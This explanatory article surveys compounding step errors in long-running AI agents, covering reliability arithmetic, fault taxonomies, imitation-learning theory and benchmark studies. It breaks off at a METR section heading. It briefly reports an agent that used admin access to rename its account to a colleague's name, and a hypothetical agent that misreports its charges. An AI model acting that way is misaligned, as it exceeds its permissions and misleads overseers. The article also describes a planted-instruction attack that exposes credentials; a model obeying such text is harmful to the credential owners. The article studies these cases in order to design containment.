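# Compounding step errors in long-running AI agents, and recovery designs that limit the damage

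## Agents, steps and kinds of fault

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results in a loop. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and run office processes, often for hours and through hundreds of steps that depend on one another. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. For example, an agent may misread a figure in the first minute and use it in a payment, a database and an email before anyone checks. Engineers call these "compounding errors", and they disagree about how fast the risk grows with the length of a task. They also disagree about the remedy. Some expect better models to make the problem negligible, while others turn to fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that keeps systems working when some of their parts go wrong.

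In a small billing job, for example, an agent must charge three customers, record each charge in a company database and email a summary to the finance team. The job might take eight steps: one to read the file of amounts due, two for each customer (charge, then record) and one to send the email.

### The loop and the software around it

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness, the software around the model, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps track of its state. The formula "agent = model + harness" is recent, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces its popularity to a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain in early 2026.

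In the second step of the billing job, the harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and a record of the run so far, including the file's contents. The model responds with a request to charge the first customer $120. The harness passes the request to the payment service and adds the reply, such as a receipt number, to the record. A step is one decision by the agent, together with the action it takes and the result it receives. The full sequence of steps in a run is the trajectory.

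*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) explains why a harness needs certain parts. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops, and without an interface to tools, the model cannot change anything outside its own text. The harness must also manage the context, because every step adds material and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Writers draw the line between agent and harness in different places. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" only for the part that picks the next action. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats any evaluation of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. The rate at which an agent gets a step right depends on both, so every reliability figure describes the two in combination. *The Horizon Gap* reports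 a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

Anthropic's guide also distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the billing job, the outcome is whether the payment service's records show that three customers paid, regardless of what the agent wrote in its email. The charges, the database rows and the email are external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own state that remain if someone restarts the agent.

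### The baseline formula

The simplest account of what length does to a run needs two quantities: N, the number of steps that must all go right, and p, the probability that any one of them does. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and nothing can repair a step that went wrong, the whole run succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^N

Reliability engineers use the same product for components in series, which together can be less reliable than the weakest component alone. If p is 99%, the eight-step billing job succeeds 92% of the time. About one run in thirteen fails, and longer jobs fail much more often.

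| Success per step | 8 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The values 0.95^20, 0.99^100 and 0.999^1000 are nearly equal because the expected number of bad steps, N × (1 − p), is exactly one in each case, which puts p^N close to 1/e, or 36.8%. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can run about ten times as many steps with the same probability of success. But to finish 1,000 steps with 99% probability, an agent needs p = 0.99999, or one bad step in 100,000.

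The formula also gives a horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at p = 0.99 the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. They call the formula only a baseline, because either of its assumptions may fail.

Steps are independent if the result of one carries no information about the others. The steps in the billing job are not independent, because if the file lists amounts in cents and the agent takes them for dollars, all three charges will be wrong. Dependence can raise or lower a run's chance of success. Suppose half of all 100-step jobs have clean data, on which the agent makes no errors, and half have messy data, on which it gets 2% of steps wrong. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 57% of runs succeed, compared with 37% if the steps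 were independent. If instead every run contains exactly one bad step, at a random place, the average step again succeeds 99% of the time, but every run fails. The average value of p therefore doesn't determine whether a long run succeeds. Much depends on the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given that the run has not failed so far, which the formula holds constant.

The assumption of no repair is just as doubtful. When a database rejects a row because of a misspelt field, an agent can read the error message and send a corrected row. Wang and colleagues use a small model of repair in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps (0.97^100). If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance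 of repair at each step, the figure rises to about 60%. These rates are illustrative rather than measured on real agents, but the results show that the repair rate can matter as much as the error rate.

Repair also makes N ambiguous. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. The number of steps in a log is therefore partly a result of failure, so a plot of success against it partly shows how failure lengthens runs.

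### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "error" can mean the cause of a mishap, the mishap itself or the damage. Researchers in dependable computing, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguish between these. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the definitions that most later work follows. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

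In the earlier example of the file in cents, the fault is the agent's misreading. The error is the figure of $12,000, instead of $120, in the agent's working record. The failure occurs when the payment service charges the customer $12,000. There may be one step or fifty between the error and the failure, and a check during that time could still catch the wrong figure. An error that is present but undetected is called latent. Some errors never do any damage, because the agent may reread the file and overwrite the figure before using it.

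As the word "adjudged" implies, identifying a fault takes judgement. One engineer will blame the model for the $12,000 and another will blame whoever left the currency unit out of the file. Under these definitions, the failure of one part is also a fault for the next. When a payment service doesn't reply, it has failed, and the missing reply is an external fault for the agent. The agent's wrong charge is in turn a fault for the accounts that the finance team prepares from it.

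Language models add another difficulty. Wang and colleagues observe that an item in an agent's state can be intact and still wrong, because its correctness depends on its meaning and on where it came from. Ordinary storage checks, such as checksums, would not catch the incorrect $12,000 figure, because they only confirm that an item has not been corrupted since the system saved it.

### Faults that stop a system and faults that do not

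How a part goes wrong matters as much as how often. A fault is easiest to handle when it makes the part stop. Schneider's 1984 paper *Byzantine Generals in Action* defined a fail-stop processor by three properties: it halts before a wrong result becomes visible to other processors, the others can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives for them to read. Another processor can then continue the work from a sound record. Schneider added that real processors have none of these properties and that most don't even approximate them well.

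At the other extreme, a faulty part may do anything, including sending plausible but false information. Engineers call such faults arbitrary or Byzantine. The second name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city trying to agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. A fault can be Byzantine without malice, as when a billing agent charges the first customer twice, skips the third and reports three successful charges.

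A system needs more copies of a program to tolerate arbitrary faults than to tolerate crashes. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, compares the number needed to tolerate t faulty copies. If faulty copies simply stop, t + 1 copies are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. If they can behave arbitrarily, the system needs 2t + 1 copies and a majority vote. Getting the copies to agree among themselves can require even more. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the copies must work correctly, so tolerating one faulty copy requires at least four in total. These counts assume that each failure affects only one copy, but three copies of the same model reading the same ambiguous file may well give the same wrong answer.

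Agent systems contain both kinds of fault, and engineers have made good progress with faults that make a component stop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose first design kept the event log, the harness and the workspace for running code in a single container, an isolated software environment. When the container failed, the log was lost. A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. In the revised design, the log is stored outside the harness. The model receives a container failure as an ordinary tool error, and a new harness can resume a crashed session from the last logged event. In Schneider's terms, the engineers gave the system storage that survives a failure and a way to detect a halt.

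No comparable mechanism halts the model itself before a wrong decision becomes visible. A model that mistakes cents for dollars produces a well-formed request for a charge, and the payment service accepts it. A harness can also turn a clean stop into a wrong result that looks like a finished job. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had cut off the directing agent. In 25 of those, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

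### Reliability, safety and containment

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The two can conflict. To test a single run for both, Wang and colleagues split a task's specification into the required outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and the budget it may spend. For the billing job, the required outcome is three charges, three matching rows and one email, and one condition is that no customer pays twice. The permitted actions cover those three accounts, that database table and that mailing list.

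A run can complete its task and still do harm. If the agent makes and records every charge correctly but then pastes the customers' full card numbers into the email, the run still counts as a success when measured by task completion. A run can also stop safely without completing its task, as when the agent notices that a $12,000 charge is far above anything the customer has paid before, charges nobody and asks a person to look.

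Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never copied the repository, and the account kept its false name. All of this could happen with every tool working as designed, so monitoring only for crashes would not have caught it.

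Containment limits how far damage can spread. The idea is old in computing. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) call error containment a primary purpose of enforced modularity, which means separating programs so that a mistake in one does not corrupt the rest. The requirement is stricter for agents, because a containment layer has to limit the harm even when the agent itself cannot be trusted, for example because somebody has hidden instructions in the file it reads. A reliability layer makes the agent complete its task correctly more often, for example by resending a rejected database row. A spending cap enforced by the payment service is part of the containment layer. It would have blocked the $12,000 charge whatever the agent's reasons for making it, but it does not help the agent make the right charge.

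Limits of this kind also rest on assumptions. In the first design of its hosted service, Anthropic ran code written by the model in the same container as the access credentials, so an attacker could expose them by planting an instruction that got the model to read its own environment. Credentials with narrower permissions would have reduced the danger, but the engineers judged that this approach relied on assumptions about what the model could not do with them, which become less safe as models improve. They therefore moved the credentials to where the code could not reach them.

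People disagree about what limits long-running agents. Some think length itself is the limit, because errors compound until long tasks fail. Others expect better models to solve the problem by making fewer errors and repairing more of them. Many engineers instead think reliability has to be built around the model, using votes, checkpoints (saved states a run can return to) and idempotency keys, which make a repeated request harmless. People also disagree about whether these recovery methods can contain an unsafe agent or only repair the work of a mistaken one.

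## The case that errors compound until long tasks fail

The formula p^N assumes that every step in a run is equally likely to fail, regardless of earlier errors. People who expect long tasks to fail often think the problem is worse than that, because a mistake puts the agent in a situation it handles badly, which leads to more mistakes. This argument predates language-model agents and comes from research on programs that learn by copying an expert.

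### One mistake leads to unfamiliar states

In imitation learning, a program observes an expert and learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation, or state. To learn to steer in a racing game, for example, it might train on images from a good player's laps. A good player rarely leaves the middle of the road, so few of the images show the verge. If the program later drifts onto the verge, it has seen few examples of what to do there and will probably steer badly again.

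Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage compounding errors can do. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the states that the expert visits, and a bad step adds at most one unit of loss. Over T steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². If each mistake affected only its own step, the excess would be about eT. The excess can grow with the square of T because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that the mistake can affect.

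With e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT is 1 and eT² is 100, so the learner makes one mistake in the mild case and gets all 100 steps wrong in the worst case. Only an unusual learner reaches the worst case. Because e is averaged over the whole run, a learner that is always wrong at the first step and right at the other 99 still has an error rate of 1% on the expert's states. If that first mistake takes it off the road permanently, it gets all 100 steps wrong. A learner with a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and that never gets back, spends about 37 of the 100 steps off it.

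Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an exact result for a gentler case, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before:

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e + 1/2

The formula fits a program that tracks whether a switch is on or off. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. With e = 0.01, the program gives an average of about 0.5 wrong answers in 10 steps and about 29 in 100, so a run ten times as long has more than fifty times as many wrong answers.

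*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no learning algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training. Errors compound less in tasks where mistakes are recoverable. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner makes mistakes at rate e in the states that it reaches itself, its excess cost is at most ueT. If an expert could steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is a small number such as 3, and the 100-step run costs at most 3 units more than the expert's. If the car has gone over a cliff, no expert can bring it back, so u can be as large as T and the limit is eT² again.

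The learner still needs a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, which the expert's recordings do not cover. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which lets the learner drive and records where it ends up. The expert then labels each of those states with the right action, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. After a few rounds, the data include many images of the verge. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

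The quantity u is also useful for thinking about agents. In the billing job, a misspelt database row has a small u because the agent can correct it in one step. A wrong total in the email to the finance team may have a large u because people may act on the figure before a correction reaches them.

### The same argument for text generators

The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. A language model is autoregressive: it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each token back as input for the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

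P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He wants a system that, before it acts, uses a model of the world to predict the results of whole sequences of actions and chooses the one that best meets its objective.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the argument to a position paper that LeCun published in 2022. After a debate at New York University in 2023, LeCun also set out the formula in a series of posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He granted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can eliminate the problem.

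This is p^N with tokens in place of steps, so it requires a far lower error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success drops below one half after 69 tokens instead of 69 steps. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a run would need an error rate of about one in 144,000 per token to finish half its runs without an error.

Imitation learning offers a mechanism for the formula. The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defence by the commenter Razied, who compares a language model to a program that has only watched an expert. A model writing chess commentary may state that a queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books do not contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue after one. It carries on as if the statement were true, and its later moves stop making sense. Researchers have since measured a related effect in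 language models, called self-conditioning. Razied thought the cure would be an internet-scale version of DAgger, a collection of models' mistakes with corrections written by people, and that nobody was likely to build one.

Miranda objects to the formula's assumptions, which are the same as those of p^N. The assumption of no repair is the easiest to dispute. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer it has written, so its chance of being right can rise as well as fall. In a small demonstration in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) started a sentence with the claim that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple and let a Llama 3 model continue it. The model retracted the claim and named Facebook instead, although in other attempts it stuck to the false claim. Developers now also use reinforcement learning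 to train models on runs the models produce themselves, which gives the models practice in the situations that follow their own mistakes.

LeCun has conceded part of this. Sawtell-Rickson reports that he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes slides from September 2025 in which the formula is labelled "assuming independence of errors". He still regards the approach as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). Sawtell-Rickson also objects that a world model makes prediction errors too, which would accumulate over a long plan.

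Another defence of LeCun in the same discussion does not need the formula. If a model writes even slightly differently from humans, its typical output becomes exponentially less probable, by the standards of human writing, as it gets longer. The model therefore has to continue text that is less and less like its training data. The essay's author accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion, because the probabilities of long sequences diverge in this way for almost any two processes that differ, and a text only has to make sense, not be one that the original writers would have produced. That seems right, but only measurement can show how well a model copes with unfamiliar text.

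Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a repair model like the one for clean and contaminated runs, but without permanent failure. If a text has a 1% chance of going off course at each token and a 10% chance of returning, the probability of being on course settles at about 91%, however long the text becomes. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test on systems whose output a program can check, such as formal proofs.

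LeCun's formula still holds if e counts only the errors that nobody repairs. Agents make such errors when they wrongly send money or messages, and when they fail to notice a mistake. The argument then depends on how often these errors occur in practice and whether their rate stays constant as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord analysed data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had given agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and had measured each task's length by the time people took to complete it. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute a person would need, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing.

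To derive the success rate, call the hazard rate λ and divide a task of t minutes into many short intervals of length d. The agent gets through each interval with probability 1 − λd, and it must get through all t/d of them. As the intervals shrink, the product (1 − λd)^(t/d) approaches exp(−λt). If h is the task length at which success falls to one half, then h = ln 2 / λ, and

success = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

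The number h is a half-life, so each additional h of task length halves the agent's chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares that chance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

By the same formula, the horizon for any required success rate q is h × log₂(1/q). At the time, the best model in METR's data was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

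| Required success rate | Horizon under the model | With h = 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32h | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15h | 9 minutes |
| 99% | h/69 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | h/693 | 5 seconds |

METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference from 19 minutes to be within the noise. The bottom rows matter more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. A factor of 69 is roughly six doublings, so on that trend an agent would reach 99% reliability on a given task about four years after reaching 50%.

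Ord fitted exponential curves, which have one adjustable number, to the success rates of six agents. Overall, they matched the data about as well as METR's own curves, which have two, though they did better for some agents and worse for others. He compared the fits by eye and called for a formal statistical test. He also warned that the result might not extend to other work, because every task could be scored automatically, involved no other agents, and had loose resource limits.

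Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak because the success curve reflects only the errors that go unrepaired. An agent that makes ten errors an hour and repairs nine has the same curve as one that makes a single error an hour and repairs none.

People's success rates on METR's tasks fell more slowly than the constant hazard rate model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so the model would put them at about 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. They may be better at repairing mistakes. But the figures also combine people of different ability, and the combined success rate of such a group always falls more slowly than an exponential curve, because those who still succeed at long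 tasks are mostly the more able. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves. In a note added in February 2026, Ord accepted a new analysis in which agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on.

### Chains of dependent steps

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids this problem by using four families of artificial tasks, in which the number of dependent steps is known exactly and a simulator checks the answer. In "ledger", the agent tracks several account balances through a series of transactions and reports one of them. In "refchain", it follows a variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractions. In "cipher", it applies a series of edits to a short string. In "toolqa", the family closest to an agent's ordinary work, it follows a hidden chain by calling a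 tool and can find each link only by inspecting the one before it.

Mittal tested nine models and analysed 10,664 trajectories. The models with open weights ranged from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task family, she compared geometric (p^N), linear and threshold declines. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 combinations. In the other eight, the decline looked abrupt, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsing.

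The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Success fell most slowly in refchain for the strongest models and fastest in cipher, where one wrong edit makes every later version of the string wrong. In toolqa, seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the sixteen-step chains.

| Model, toolqa tasks | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
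|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are worse than the geometric formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B solved 87% of the eight-step chains, which implies 76% (87% squared) at sixteen steps, but the model solved 13%. Tests on short chains alone would not have revealed this drop. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen runs per figure, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

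Some of the other results suggest that compounding was not the only factor. If success depended only on getting every step right, success rates should fall as chains get longer. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better on four-step chains (53%) than on two-step ones (20%), and the small Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen. Formatting may partly explain this, since Mittal found that 21% of trajectories contained a turn that the harness could not read as a valid action.

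She also reports that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. She reads this as a rising hazard rate, but the average includes steps taken after the first mistake. Once a balance in the ledger is wrong, later balances will be wrong too, even if the agent does every new sum correctly. Accuracy would therefore fall during a run even if the chance of a fresh mistake never changed. The result is better evidence that errors persist, as in the example of the switch, than that agents become more error-prone.

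Mittal also tested the effect of the number of steps separately from that of the amount of text in the model's context. In the ordinary version of the first three task families, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. When she shortened the context but kept the same number of steps, the factor was about 0.50, so success fell faster. She concludes that the number of steps lowers success, not the length of the text. But the shortened context had also lost some of the agent's own earlier working, so the test mainly shows that removing this material is harmful.

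Mittal's projections for real work are the weakest part of the paper. Using the geometric formula and an average reliability of 0.61 per step, she projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The published figures may be averages over models and tasks, raised by a few very reliable combinations, but they do not follow from the stated formula and are not a sound guide to how agents perform in production.

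The tasks also leave out much of what happens in real work. In a cipher task, a wrong edit triggers no error message or failed test, and there is no second route to the answer. A coding agent gets compiler errors and test results, and many of its steps can be imperfect without ruining the program. Artificial chains therefore come close to measuring how errors compound without repair. But real work can be harder in other ways, because it can involve ambiguous instructions and payments that the agent cannot reverse. Mittal acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended work. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 perform.

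### Where longer tasks break

More realistic evidence comes from HORIZON, a set of tests built by lengthening existing tasks step by step. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's repeated failures do not make the task count as longer.

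The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. For operating systems and databases, they inserted extra steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks or additional filters. For websites and robots, they joined several separate tasks into one. In each domain, success stayed fairly steady or declined gently at first and then dropped sharply, but the point where it dropped varied a great deal. Web agents' success collapsed after very small extensions, while operating system and database agents held up for longer. Robot agents' success declined steeply almost from the start. A robot agent might reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when a task required three moves in a row.

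If every added part has the same chance of success, as p^N assumes, the first addition lowers the completion rate by the most percentage points and later ones lower it by less and less. For example, an agent that completes 80% of single tasks should complete 64% of pairs and 51% of triples. A gentle decline followed by a sharp drop means instead that the later parts are harder or that the agent is in a worse condition when it reaches them. That pattern fits the older argument from imitation learning better than it fits a constant hazard rate, but it does not prove that earlier mistakes are the reason, because an agent may also lose track of its instructions as the record of the run grows.

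To find the causes, Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model sort failed runs into seven categories. Some of the examples clearly show errors compounding. In one, an agent builds an intermediate table without excluding deleted records, and every later analysis reuses the table, so those figures are inflated too. In another, which they class as a planning error, an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data, so there is no backup to restore when the move fails.

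The researchers attributed 72.5% of failures to what happens during the run and 27.5% to limits in the agent's design, such as its memory. The accumulation of earlier errors is only one of four categories in the larger share, alongside misread instructions, bad plans and undetected changes in the environment, so the 72.5% does not measure compounding. The labels are also uncertain. When the researchers compared the language model's labels with one person's on 40 failed runs, agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts who independently labelled 40 failed runs agreed less with each other (0.61).

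Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because early planning mistakes spread through later actions and become hard to undo. They recommend checking and repairing plans during the run and improving memory for long-standing constraints. Their evidence shows where one generation of agents broke down, but finding out how much further a stronger model would get before failing would require comparing successive generations on the same tasks.

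## The case that better models outgrow the problem

The formula p^N, which shows how a small chance of error per step can ruin long runs, also implies that a small reduction in that chance should make much longer runs possible. People who expect better models to outgrow the problem rely on this arithmetic and on measurements of how fast the tasks agents can complete have been getting longer.

### What a small improvement is worth

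To find the horizon H for a target success rate s, set the probability of completing H steps equal to s and take logarithms:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 0.5, an agent that gets 90% of its steps right has a horizon of about 7 steps. Raising p to 99% lengthens the horizon to 69 steps, and raising it to 99.9% lengthens it to 693. The second increase in p is a tenth the size of the first but adds about ten times as many steps.

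When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, however low the rate already is. But on a test that scores single steps, each halving raises the score by less than the one before.

| 50% horizon | Success per step needed | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 91.7% | |
| 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
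| 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 steps | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 256 steps | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short questions can make progress seem to stall while the length of feasible tasks is still growing exponentially. The paper makes the same assumptions as LeCun and offers the result only as an illustration. By this arithmetic, LeCun's point that training cannot eliminate errors matters less, because any finite task needs only a low enough error rate. The disagreement is then about whether developers can keep halving the error rate.

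### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. In their test, the model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The words given in each turn are the plan and the dictionary contains the knowledge the model needs, so the test measures only execution.

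The researchers could lengthen the task by adding turns or putting more words into each turn. They counted every lookup and addition as a step, so their steps are much smaller than those of an agent calling tools.

In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were constant, that would mean about 95% success per turn, which is hard to reconcile with its nearly perfect first turn.

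Larger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. Greater knowledge can't explain the benefit, because the task requires none. When tested on each part separately, the models looked up words and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Keeping track of state while doing something else seems to be the difficult part.

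### Self-conditioning

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore comes from new mistakes, which Mittal's averages could not separate from earlier ones.

There were two plausible causes. Models may handle long inputs less well, whatever the inputs contain, or they may make more errors because their own earlier errors are in the input, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The format and number of turns stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the share of wrong answers.

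Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But they were still vulnerable to self-conditioning. The researchers attribute this to the way a language model learns to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, since a series of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another wrong total.

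Imitation learning predicts this mechanism, and if nothing counteracted it, larger models alone would not outgrow the problem. But Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason in writing before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

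That last detail limits how far the result applies to agents. The dictionary and all the words stay in the model's input, so the model can ignore its old totals and add everything up again. A billing agent, however, has to rely on its record of which customers it has already charged.

Simpler remedies helped less. Gemma3 models that were prompted, but not trained, to write out their reasoning still became less accurate as errors accumulated. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the check. Showing the model only its last few turns worked well, but only because this task requires nothing older than the latest total.

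Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, to see whether self-conditioning affects realistic work. They judged that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These are rough estimates, and some of the runs they quote show an agent repeating a useless search, which could have other causes.

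### More steps in one turn

In the last main experiment, the researchers gave each model all the words in a single turn and measured how many it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, managed no more than about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

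Assuming independent errors, the horizon formula converts these scores to about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither error rate would show up on a test of single additions, which is what the paper's title refers to. The exact scores are less certain because the researchers ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times each. They also note that a model could in theory learn to add a long list in parallel instead of in sequence. When they replaced addition with multiplying a chain of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, reasoning again made a large difference.

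Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many actions to choose from and more than one plan may work. They tested models from 2025, so the scores are now out of date. METR has since provided the best record of progress on more realistic tasks.

### METR's time horizon

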